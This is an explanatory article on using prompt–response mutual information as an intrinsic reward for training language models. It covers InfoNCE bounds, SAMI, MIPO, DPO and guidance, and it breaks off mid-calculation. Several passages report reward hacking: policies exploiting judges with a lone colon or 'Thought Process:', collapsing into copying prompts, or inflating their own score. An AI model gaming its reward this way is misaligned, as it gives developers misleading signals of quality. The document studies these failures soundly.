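# Mutual information between prompts and responses as a training signal for language models

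## What the signal is and why it is sought

Mutual information is a quantity from information theory that measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between prompts and responses measures how strongly a language model's output depends on the prompt. Researchers have trained models to increase this quantity, or a variant that measures how strongly a response depends on added text, such as a user's preferences or a written principle.

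The training score comes from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label responses or write a program to check them. Such a score is called an intrinsic reward. External rewards, which are more common, come from people, another model or a checking program. Researchers have not settled when an intrinsic reward can replace an external one and when it can only supplement it.

### How language models assign probabilities and learn from rewards

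A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns each response a probability given a prompt. It can generate a response by sampling one token at a time. It can also score an existing response by computing its probability, even if it generated that response for a different prompt. Mutual information training depends on this ability to score the same response under several prompts.

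*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in very large collections of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good example responses. Its responses may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, so developers add a stage in which the model learns from judgements of its responses. All training after pre-training is called post-training.

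There are two common ways to learn from such judgements. In online reinforcement learning, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, a reward scores each one, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy then writes responses to the next batch. Two such algorithms are PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits the size of each update, and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each response's reward with those of a group of responses to the same prompt. The other way is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It usually trains offline on a fixed collection of paired responses, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

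Both methods measure change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. Online training usually does this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. DPO's loss is derived from the same penalised objective, so it includes the penalty implicitly. Without the penalty, a policy can learn to produce responses that score well only because the reward is flawed.

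### Three kinds of external reward

To get a reward from human preferences, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. Comparing answers is easier than writing them, but annotators must still be paid, and their labels are noisy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators tend to favour long answers and fluent wrong ones, and their standards drift over time. Some questions have no single right preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels express no real opinion at all. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

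More data of the same kind would not fix every such fault. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and finds that training still amplifies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, because the preferences themselves are biased.

An AI judge is a language model that does the annotator's work. It is far cheaper, and Liu and colleagues cite results in which it matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. But judges have biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) notes that they tend to favour responses in a particular position and longer responses regardless of quality, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they also tend to favour particular model families. Attackers have also found judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon, according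 to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies. In one training run against a susceptible judge, about 94% of the policy's outputs eventually consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

The remaining source is a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. It takes little work to produce once the checker exists, and it is usually less noisy than a preference label, but it applies only where an answer can be right or wrong. It doesn't measure tone, and it is little help in judging whether an explanation suits its reader. On hard problems, a policy may also produce so few correct answers that it has little to learn from. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject about 7% to 14% of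 right ones, mostly because of format or notation. Unit tests, by contrast, sometimes accept wrong programs.

Gupta and Joshi find that when such errors are random, they mostly slow learning, but when they reward a wrong response that the policy can learn to produce, they may cause training to stall or collapse. An intrinsic reward avoids the annotator's noise and the checker's narrow scope, but it also has to be tested for the second kind of error, because a policy may still find a way to get high scores for poor answers.

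*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) argues for trying this signal because good human data are expensive, models are moving past average human ability, and much of intelligence lies outside tasks a program can check. The argument is strongest for work such as fitting an explanation to a particular reader, where no checker exists. It is weaker for school mathematics, where checkers are cheap and fairly accurate.

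### Entropy, mutual information and a worked example

Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. For responses it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of a response averaged over all prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. H(Y|X) is the unpredictability that remains, on average, once the prompt is known. Mutual information is the difference between them:

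I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information between prompts and responses is high when responses vary a lot from prompt to prompt but little for any one prompt. It is zero for a model that always gives the same reply and for one that ignores the prompt and replies at random.

Mutual information is an average over many pairs of prompt and response. The value for a single pair is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

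PMI(x;y) = log [p(y|x) / p(y)]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when the response is more probable for this prompt than for prompts in general, and negative when it is less probable. It also equals log [p(x|y) / p(x)], by Bayes' rule, so a response has high PMI when a reader could guess the prompt from the response alone.

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts and three possible responses: A, B, and a generic one, G, such as "It depends."

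| Response | Probability, prompt 1 | Probability, prompt 2 | Average | PMI, prompt 1 | PMI, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.92 | 0.47 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For prompt 1 and response A, the PMI is log(0.4/0.25), or 0.47. Weighting the PMI of each response by the response's probability under prompt 1 and summing gives 0.4 × 0.47 − 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0, about 0.096. Prompt 2 gives the same figure by symmetry, so the mutual information is about 0.096 nats. Subtracting the entropies, H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1.040 − 0.943, gives the same result up to rounding.

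G is the most probable response to both prompts, but its PMI is zero because it is equally likely under each. If training removed G and divided its probability between A and B in their existing proportions, A and B would have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for prompt 1 and the reverse for prompt 2. The mutual information would then double to 0.193. It would reach its maximum of log 2, about 0.693, if the model always answered prompt 1 with A and prompt 2 with B. Swapping the two responses would give the same maximum, because the calculation doesn't depend on which response is correct.

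Conditional mutual information is the same average with a third variable held fixed. Let c be a context, meaning text added to the prompt to steer the response. Then I(Y;C|X) is the average of

log [p(y|x,c) / p(y|x)],

where p(y|x) averages over the contexts that might have come with the prompt. Nam and colleagues give the example of a request to explain random variables. One user has a doctorate in mathematics, and another is in 7th grade and has just met probability. A stock textbook paragraph that is equally probable for both users scores about zero, even though it is on topic. An explanation pitched at one of them scores above zero when paired with that user. Holding the prompt fixed takes away the credit a response would otherwise earn merely for sticking to the subject.

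### From dull replies to alignment

Speech recognition researchers were using maximum mutual information as a training criterion by 1986. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) brought it to neural dialogue systems in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* because they wanted to stop such systems from answering so often with "I don't know". That phrase appeared in 0.45% of the sentences in their film-subtitle training data, but it and three other stock phrases made up 32% of the standard model's responses. The standard objective favored safe phrases because they fit almost any question. For the question "How old are you?", the model gave "I don't know" a higher average log-probability (−0.79) than "Twenty-five" (−1.64).

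Their remedy was to choose the response that maximises

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y),

which is the PMI when λ is 1. They trained the models in the ordinary way and applied this score only when picking a reply. Used directly, it tended to pick ungrammatical sentences, because subtracting log p(y) penalises fluent language along with dull language. One fix was to apply the penalty only to the opening words. The other was to draw up a long list of probable replies and rerank them with a backward model, which estimates how probable the prompt is given the reply. On Twitter conversations the reranked replies came closer to human ones by BLEU, a measure of word overlap (5.22 against 4.31), and the share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges preferred them by a small margin, though their instructions told them to favour specific replies over generic ones, which is the very property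 the method selects for.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) turned the score into a reinforcement learning reward. The policy wrote candidate replies, and fixed forward and backward models scored each finished one. The forward term, the probability of the reply given the conversation so far, kept the reward from favouring replies that no ordinary speaker would give. In a further stage, two copies of the system talked to each other, and the mutual information score made up half of a combined reward. The other half rewarded replies that were easy to answer and did not repeat the speaker's previous turn. Simulated conversations with the combined system lasted 4.48 turns on average before going dull, against 3.40 for mutual information reranking and 2.68 for the standard model. Judges preferred the combined system's whole conversations 72%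 of the time and the reranking system's 12%, but on single replies the two were nearly level, at 40% to 36%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the mutual information reward from the rest of the mixture.

In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a larger dialogue model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Reranking 16 candidate replies with a backward model again gave more varied output, at a slight cost in BLEU. The researchers then tried reinforcement learning with the backward probability as the only reward. The reward rose steadily on held-out data, but the policy collapsed into repeating the user's sentence. Copying is optimal under this reward because a copy of the prompt identifies the prompt perfectly. Earlier recurrent networks had not collapsed this way, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the greater capacity of the transformer, the network design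 behind current language models, allowed it to reach this optimum. They did not restrain the policy during training and left that to later work.

Meanwhile, researchers in robotics and simulated control were using mutual information to learn behaviour without a task reward. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gave an agent a set of numbered options and rewarded it when a second network could infer from the agent's final position which option it had followed. The reward was log q − log p, where q is the probability the network assigns to the true option and p is that option's prior probability. This reward estimates the backward form of the PMI. On a noisy grid with 30 options, the agent learned to reach different places under different options.

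Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied the idea to simulated bodies with legs. Their method scored every state the agent passed through, made each skill as random as possible while keeping it recognisable, and sampled all skills equally often. In the 2016 method, the agent learned how often to use each option and soon practised only a handful. A language model's training set fixes the mix of prompts, much as equal sampling fixes the mix of skills, so a policy cannot raise its score by neglecting some prompts.

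A simulated two-legged runner called the half cheetah learned, without any task reward, to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. In several benchmark environments one of the learned skills solved the task, but identifying that skill required the task reward, because the intrinsic signal had produced distinct behaviours without ranking them by usefulness.

Researchers began using the signal to align large language models in 2024, when *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues) used it to tie responses to written principles. Nam and colleagues extended it to ordinary prompts and user contexts, and *UpSkill* (2026) applied skill discovery to language models.

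### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what policy training would produce if it reached the exact optimum of its objective, but not how close a real run comes to that optimum or whether the optimum is desirable.

Much of the experimental work is offline. Researchers build training data from the reference model's responses, train on it, and compare the trained model with the original. When the aim is to follow a principle or suit a user, a judge, usually another language model, picks the better of two responses. This directly tests what the signal should improve, but a judge's bias toward longer responses or a particular style can be mistaken for improvement, so a fair comparison has to control for length and style.

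Tests with right answers don't depend on a judge's taste, but they don't show where a gain comes from. Training may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only concentrate probability on responses the model already favoured, which is known as sharpening. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, helps distinguish the two. Sharpening can raise the score for a single attempt while the score for many attempts stays flat or falls. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which random rewards improved one Qwen model's mathematics score nearly as much as correct rewards did, while models from other families gained little or got worse. A rise in accuracy is therefore more convincing when it appears in several model families and exceeds the gain from a meaningless reward.

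Online reinforcement learning is a harder test of the reward, because the policy keeps generating new responses and can move towards whatever scores highest. The 2019 dialogue model learned to copy in this setting. Short online runs can show that a reward is useful early in training, but finding out whether the gain lasts requires a long run, with quality measured independently of the reward throughout.

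## How mutual information becomes a contrastive training loss

The PMI of a response depends on p(y), the response's probability averaged over all the prompts a user might have sent. A language model computes p(y|x) in one pass through the network, but computing p(y) takes a separate pass for every prompt. Contrastive learning avoids computing this average by training a model to pick out the one true pair of prompt and response from several mismatched ones. The task is easier the more the response depends on the prompt, so good performance is evidence of high mutual information.

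### Picking one true response out of N

In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE, a loss built on this test. They applied it to speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments, and it can be used directly on prompts and responses.

Take a prompt x and N responses. One of them, the positive, comes from p(y|x). The other N − 1, the negatives, come from p(y), which means that they answer randomly drawn prompts. A scoring function f(x,y), the critic, gives each response a number, and a softmax turns the N numbers into probabilities. The loss is the average negative log of the probability on the positive, y₁:

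L = −E log [exp f(x,y₁) / Σⱼ exp f(x,yⱼ)]

The loss is log N if the critic gives every response the same score, and zero if it always assigns probability 1 to the positive.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible critic. If response i is the positive, the probability of drawing the whole set is p(yᵢ|x) multiplied by p(yⱼ) for every other response. Each position is equally likely to hold the positive, so dividing by the sum over all N possibilities and cancelling the common factors leaves

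P(i is the positive) = [p(yᵢ|x)/p(yᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(yⱼ|x)/p(yⱼ)].

The loss is lowest when the critic's softmax matches this probability. Adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt does not change the softmax, so the match fixes the critic only up to a term that depends on the prompt:

f*(x,y) = PMI(x;y) + a(x),

where a(x) can be any function of x. N does not appear in this formula. The best critic is the same with one negative as with a thousand.

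If the test runs the other way, with one response and N prompts that might have produced it, the free term is a function of the response. It can absorb p(y), which also depends only on the response, so the best critic is log p(y|x) plus any function of y. A language model already computes log p(y|x), so this direction doesn't require training a critic.

### The bound and its ceiling

InfoNCE is useful here because a low loss guarantees a certain amount of mutual information:

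I(X;Y) ≥ log N − L

The original derivation relied on an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first full proof, which is short. Let r be exp f(x,y₁) divided by the average of exp f(x,yⱼ) over the N responses, so that log N − L is the average of log r. Now imagine shuffled sets, in which all N responses, including y₁, come from p(y). The KL divergence between true sets and shuffled sets is exactly I(X;Y), because they differ only in how y₁ relates to x. Applying the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, with u equal to r times the ratio of a set's shuffled probability to its true probability, gives

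E_true[log r] − I(X;Y) ≤ E_shuffled[r] − 1.

In a shuffled set, nothing distinguishes y₁ from the other responses, so r averages exactly 1 and the right-hand side is zero. This leaves the bound, which holds for any critic.

The bound also cannot exceed log N, however much information the two texts share. The positive's own score is one of the N scores in the denominator, so r is at most N. With one negative, the limit is log 2, about 0.693 nats. The bound can be loose even when the mutual information is well below the limit. In the example with two prompts and the responses A, B and G, the mutual information is 0.096 nats, but the best critic with one negative gives a bound of only 0.049 nats.

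A different lower bound would not solve the problem in general. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), McAllester and Stratos considered any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N sampled pairs and, whatever the distribution, is correct with probability at least 0.99. They proved that when N is at least 50, the computed bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 0.96. For a million samples, this limit is about 33 nats.

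Their related theorem on KL divergence explains the difficulty. Suppose someone uses N samples from q to certify that p has a large divergence from q. If q is replaced with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N, the divergence falls to at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, none of the N samples is drawn from p, so they don't reveal the replacement. A guaranteed lower bound has to allow for that possibility. The number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the mutual information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) notes.

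Having a language model's conditional probabilities is not enough to avoid the limit. The KL theorem holds even when p is known exactly, and in the version for mutual information, only the averages, such as p(y), are unknown. The limit disappears for a fixed list of M prompts because p(y) is then a computable finite sum, but the mutual information itself cannot exceed log M, which is 8.5 nats for 5,000 prompts.

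These results limit measurement more than training. Poole and colleagues point out that small batches are enough to fit the best critic, but accurately estimating high mutual information requires large ones. Training can therefore move a policy in the right direction even when the bound is far below the true mutual information. But a bound that levels off near log N is not evidence that the mutual information has stopped growing.

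### SAMI: matching responses to constitutions

When p(y|x) is available, Poole and colleagues use it as the critic directly:

I(X;Y) ≥ E [(1/K) Σᵢ log ( p(yᵢ|xᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ p(yᵢ|xⱼ)) )]

Given K pairs of prompt and response, the prompts from the other K − 1 pairs serve as mismatches for each response. The expression is a lower bound on the mutual information if the average in the denominator includes the response's own prompt, and an upper bound if it covers only the mismatched prompts.

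Fränken and colleagues built SAMI (Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information) on the lower bound. They hold the prompt fixed and vary a constitution, a short list of written principles, so the target is the conditional mutual information I(Y;C|X). First, a language model writes principles together with their opposites, for instance that a summary should be concise or that it should be long. Drawing one version of each principle gives a constitution. For each prompt, SAMI draws two constitutions, c₁ and c₂, and the model writes a response under each. It then scores both responses under both constitutions, which gives a two-by-two matrix of log-probabilities. Here is an invented example:

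| | y₁, written under c₁ | y₂, written under c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability given c₁ | −40 | −46 |
| Log-probability given c₂ | −43 | −44 |

Normalising each column gives the estimated probability that each constitution produced that column's response. The correct constitution gets 0.95 for y₁ and 0.88 for y₂. Normalising each row gives the estimated probability that each response belongs to that row's constitution. The correct response gets 0.998 for c₁ but only 0.27 for c₂. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal for the matching pairs and zeros elsewhere. SAMI averages the row and column losses and updates the model to reduce that average.

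The column term is the bound with a known conditional. For the row term, Fränken and colleagues also assume that P(y|x), the probability of a response averaged over constitutions, is the same for all the sampled responses. By Bayes' rule, if all constitutions are equally likely, the probability of a constitution given a response is proportional to π(y|x,c)/P(y|x), where π is the model. The assumption lets them drop P(y|x).

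Real responses differ widely in P(y|x), partly because longer ones are less probable. This causes the error in the second row of the example. Each response is more probable under its own constitution than under the other, but y₂ is so improbable in general that y₁ is more probable than y₂ even under c₂. Dividing every entry by its column's average probability before normalising the rows would raise the 0.27 to 0.95. Without that correction, the row term is still a valid lower bound, because the proof works for any critic, but it is a loose one. In the example it is 0.04 nats, compared with 0.61 for the column term. Part of its gradient also increases the overall probability of y₂, which has nothing to do with following c₂. Fränken and colleagues attribute a drift towards longer responses to the way the loss normalises over responses.

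SAMI trains in three iterations, each starting again from the original model and using responses written by the latest trained model. Most of the models took only two, four and six gradient steps in the successive iterations, on batches of 128 prompts. Training was this short because longer runs could turn the output into gibberish. A KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but it complicated the algorithm and did not help in early tests. The model wrote its responses at temperature 0, choosing the most probable token each time. The bound assumes random samples, so in practice SAMI raises an approximation to it.

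### MIPO: the same contrast inside DPO

Nam and colleagues put the contrast into the training data and kept a standard training algorithm, DPO. In their method, MIPO (Mutual Information Preference Optimization), the reference model writes the chosen response to a prompt x and the rejected response to a different, randomly picked prompt x′. DPO then trains the model on both as responses to x, and no step checks the quality of the chosen response.

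To see why DPO on such pairs has anything to do with mutual information, start from the penalised objective that DPO shares with online reinforcement learning. For a reward r(x,y), the policy π should maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖ref),

where ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The maximum is at

π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows because, for each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. Solving for the reward gives

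r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and its probabilities determine that reward up to a term that depends on the prompt. This means a policy can be used to score its own responses without a separate reward model.

InfoNCE with one negative compares just two scores, for the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r. Its loss simplifies to −E log σ(f(x,y_c) − f(x,y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Put the reward formula in place of f, with the policy in training as π. Both responses are scored against the same prompt, so the two β log Z(x) terms cancel, and what remains is the DPO loss:

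L = −E log σ( β log [π(y_c|x)/ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x)/ref(y_r|x)] )

The best critic for InfoNCE is already known: it is the PMI plus a function of the prompt. In MIPO the positives come from ref(y|x) and the negatives from ref(y), the reference model's average over prompts, so the PMI is the reference model's. Setting β log [π(y|x)/ref(y|x)] equal to log [ref(y|x)/ref(y)] + a(x) and solving for the policy gives

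π*(y|x) ∝ ref(y|x) × [ref(y|x)/ref(y)]^(1/β).

This is the policy that MIPO would reach with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent it. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a measure of how specific that response is to the prompt, raised to the power 1/β. Nam and colleagues write their objective without β, which amounts to setting it to 1, but they trained with a β of 0.1, so the exponent was 10.

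For prompt 1 of the running example, the ratio ref(y|x)/ref(y) is 1.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 1 for G. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row below. For prompt 2, the values for A and B are swapped.

| Policy | A | B | G | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.096 |
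| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.271 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.99 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.685 |

The generic response G has a PMI of zero, so its weight never changes. Its share of responses falls only because the weight of A grows. G is still a common reply at β = 1. By β = 0.1 it almost never appears, and the mutual information is close to its maximum of 0.693.

The table uses the true average over prompts, which includes prompt 1. MIPO excludes it because x′ must differ from x. With only two prompts, all negatives for prompt 1 would then come from prompt 2, and A would rise to 0.75 at β = 1. With thousands of prompts, the exclusion makes little difference for a generic response, but it does matter for one that only a single prompt would elicit. Excluding the prompt removes the PMI's upper limit of log M, which holds when the prompt is included because ref(y) is then at least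 ref(y|x)/M. The same exclusion turns the lower bound of Poole and colleagues into an upper bound.

### The same formula without training

A technique for generating text has nearly the same form. Classifier-free guidance began in image generation as a way of making pictures follow their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. For a prompt x it aims to sample from a distribution proportional to

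p(y|x)^γ / p(y)^(γ−1),

where γ is the guidance strength and γ = 1 is ordinary sampling. Collecting the powers in MIPO's optimum gives ref(y|x)^(1+1/β) / ref(y)^(1/β), which is the same expression with γ = 1 + 1/β. A β of 1 corresponds to a guidance strength of 2, and a β of 0.1 to a strength of 11.

Unlike MIPO, guidance runs the model twice for each token, with and without the prompt, and extrapolates from the log-probabilities without the prompt through those with it. It renormalises at every token, so it can't favour a word because of what that word leads to later, whereas MIPO's optimum weights whole responses. Guidance also takes p(y) to be the probability of the text with the prompt deleted, not an average over other prompts. It nearly doubles the computation every time someone uses the model, while MIPO adds computation only during training.

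Experiments with guidance give some idea of how the formula affects a model. At a strength of 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. Scores on most other benchmarks also improved, with WinoGrande and the harder half of the ARC science questions the main exceptions. The assistant model GPT4All did not follow an instruction to answer enthusiastically until the researchers set the strength to 5. On grade-school math problems with written reasoning, mild guidance produced more answers in a valid format and more correct answers. Strong guidance kept the format valid but lowered accuracy.

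That last result is a reason to be cautious with small values of β, since the optimum at β = 0.1 lies at more than twice the strength used for GPT4All. A real MIPO run probably stops far short of that optimum, because Nam and colleagues used very low learning rates and usually made one pass through the data.

### What the rejected response stands for

The derivation of the optimum works for any source of rejected responses. If chosen responses come from a distribution P and rejected ones, independently, from a distribution Q, DPO pushes the policy towards

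π* ∝ ref × [P/Q]^(1/β).

The choice of negatives therefore determines what the policy will move away from. Nam and colleagues compare three choices. When the aim is to suit a user, P is ref(y|x,c), the reference model's responses given the prompt and the user's context.

When the context is missing, the reference model generates the rejected response from the prompt alone. If the prompt asks for an explanation of random variables without describing the reader, the model gives its default explanation, and training moves the policy away from it. When the context is random, the rejected response answers the same prompt for another user, such as the mathematician instead of the 7th-grader. Over many draws, these rejected responses represent the average response across users, which appears in the definition of conditional mutual information. A single draw only roughly approximates that average,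 but it may differ more clearly from the chosen response.

Nam and colleagues treat ref(y|x) and the average of ref(y|x,c′) over contexts c′ as estimates of one distribution, because the two are equal in probability theory. A language model's outputs need not satisfy that identity. Without information about the user, a model may give a stock answer that it would give to hardly any particular user. Comparing against a missing context then penalises the stock answer, while comparing against random contexts penalises answers that suit other users.

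Reshuffled negatives reuse the chosen responses of other training examples, so no new text has to be generated. MIPO and ordinary fine-tuning can therefore train on exactly the same responses, so comparing them isolates the effect of the contrast. The drawback is that a reshuffled negative usually comes from a different prompt than the chosen response, as well as a different context. The relevant quantity is then I(Y;X,C), which equals I(Y;X) + I(Y;C|X). A policy can do well on such pairs by distinguishing topics, without using any information about the user.

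An experiment by van den Oord and colleagues shows the same problem in speech. They trained networks with InfoNCE and tested how well the learned features identified speech sounds. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from other recordings by the same speaker, but 57.3% when they came from recordings by a mix of speakers, presumably because the networks could often reject a negative by the voice alone.

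When the input is only a prompt, there is no separate context to leave out, so the negatives are either random or reshuffled. Both kinds approximate the average over prompts. Reshuffling breaks the assumption that draws are independent, because each response appears once as chosen and once as rejected, but the negatives still represent the same average.

Nam and colleagues also try several negatives for each chosen response, expecting an improvement because a larger N tightens the bound. But standard DPO takes pairs, so each extra negative adds another two-way comparison with its own ceiling of log 2. This suggests that extra negatives help by making the estimate of Q less noisy. Negatives made of random letters and digits carry almost no information about which response fits the prompt, because a critic can reject them all without ranking one real response above another.

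### A frozen score and a moving one

MIPO and SAMI differ in which model's probabilities define the mutual information. In MIPO, the reference model generates all the responses before training begins, and the reward implied by the data is the reference model's PMI, which stays fixed as the policy trains. In SAMI, the loss uses the probabilities of the model being trained, so each update changes the quantity that the next update will raise. Trained versions of the model also generate the responses for later iterations.

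If the score is log π(y|x,c) − log π(y|x), with both terms computed under the current policy, training can raise it by making y less probable when the context is absent, without changing the response that a user with that context receives. Nam and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, so they prefer to compute the score with a frozen reference model. The reference model is also a reliable guide to ordinary language, so a garbled response that happens to identify its prompt scores lower under it than under a policy that has itself drifted into garbled text.

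The frozen score can only strengthen distinctions already present in the reference model's probabilities. A response to which that model assigns equal probability for the 7th-grader and the mathematician scores zero throughout training. SAMI could in principle build on its own progress, because a slightly better model would write more distinctive responses for the next iteration. It still needs at least a weak initial link between principles and behaviour, which Fränken and colleagues list among the conditions for the method to work. MIPO could gain the same advantage if the whole procedure were repeated with the trained policy as the new reference model, but it would then lose the protection of a fixed score.

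### Preference training as mutual information

DPO normally trains on human preferences. If its loss is a form of InfoNCE, ordinary preference training should also count as raising mutual information. Two groups reached that conclusion in 2025 and used it to design new losses.

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, define a variable C that is 1 when annotators chose a response and 0 when they rejected it. They read DPO as raising I(Y;C|X), the information that a response carries about its label, with InfoNCE as the estimator. They then replace InfoNCE with another lower bound, which leads to the loss

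−log π(y_c|x) + π(y_r|x)/ref(y_r|x).

The new loss was designed to address a known fault in DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between a term for the chosen response and a term for the rejected one, so training can lower the chosen response's probability as long as it lowers the rejected response's probability faster. The new loss directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and it pushes down a rejected response less strongly as that response becomes less likely. MIPO uses the standard DPO loss, so it can have the same fault.

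In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025), Lv, Sun and colleagues treat the two variables in the mutual information as models. They imagine one model that produces the preferred responses and another that produces the dispreferred ones, and they describe preference training as raising the policy's mutual information with the preferred model. With some approximations, they derive DPO from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, an older lower bound on mutual information. Poole and colleagues had shown that estimates of this bound from samples are neither upper nor lower bounds on mutual information, so the link between DPO and mutual information is looser than the word "bound" suggests. Lv and colleagues have a different objection to the bound, which is that its gradients vary widely when there are few negatives. Their replacement, an estimator based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence,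 was steadier in a test on synthetic data with a single negative.

They also conclude that preference training cannot give a model abilities it lacked, because the preferred model only reweights the reference model's outputs and can't produce anything to which the reference model gives zero probability. The algebra is right, and it applies equally to MIPO's optimum. But a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability, so the condition rules out very little. Under this definition, raising a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to one in two would not count as a new ability.

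Both groups still need preference labels. The algebra they share with MIPO describes how a loss extracts information from pairs, but not where the pairs come from. In a preference dataset, the label is an annotator's judgement, which is an external reward, so training strengthens the dependence between responses and human approval. MIPO's labels record only which prompt or context the reference model had when it wrote the text. A computer can produce any number of these labels without annotators because they involve no judgement of quality. MIPO therefore marks the reference model's response to x as chosen even if it is wrong or rude.

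## What the mathematics implies about right and wrong answers

One way to judge the signal is to work out what a policy that maximised it perfectly would do. Nam and colleagues derive that policy but do not examine how it treats right and wrong answers. The calculations below are deductions from their formula and the definition of mutual information, using invented probabilities.

### The most that a response can score

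The PMI equals log [p(x|y)/p(x)], and the probability p(x|y) cannot exceed 1, so

PMI(x;y) ≤ −log p(x).

The pointwise mutual information between a prompt and a response reaches its maximum when the model gives that response to that prompt and never to any other. For 1,000 equally likely prompts, the maximum is log 1,000, about 6.9 nats. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, whether the response is right or wrong.

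Worked solutions to mathematics problems usually score close to the ceiling because they repeat details of the problem. *UpSkill* includes an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's amount and David's, which is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. A model that multiplied by four instead of dividing would get 1,600 pounds for David and a difference of 1,400. Both solutions mention the three people and the 400 pounds, so a reader could identify the question from either one. Among 1,000 questions, both would score about 6.9 nats.

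The ceiling also helps identify scores that are not true mutual information. *UpSkill* adds a strategy number from 1 to 5 to each question and rewards responses that depend on the number. With five equally likely numbers, the mutual information cannot exceed log 5, or 1.6 nats, yet in two runs with a Qwen model the average score reached 8.05. The score is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. Each ratio compares the token's probability with an unweighted average over the five numbers, even if earlier tokens have already revealed the number. The score can therefore count the same information several times.

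### A thousand questions

Suppose the 1,000 prompts are questions. For one of them, the reference model gives a correct solution with probability 0.3, a wrong solution with probability 0.5 and "I don't know" with probability 0.2. The two solutions occur only for this question, while "I don't know" is equally likely for every question.

Averaged over the questions, the correct solution has a probability of 0.0003 and the wrong one 0.0005. Each is 1,000 times more probable for this question than on average, so both have a PMI of 6.9 nats. "I don't know" has a PMI of zero. At β = 1, MIPO's optimum multiplies each response's probability for this question by the ratio of that probability to its average, which gives weights of 300, 500 and 0.2. Dividing the weights by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.375, 0.625 and 0.

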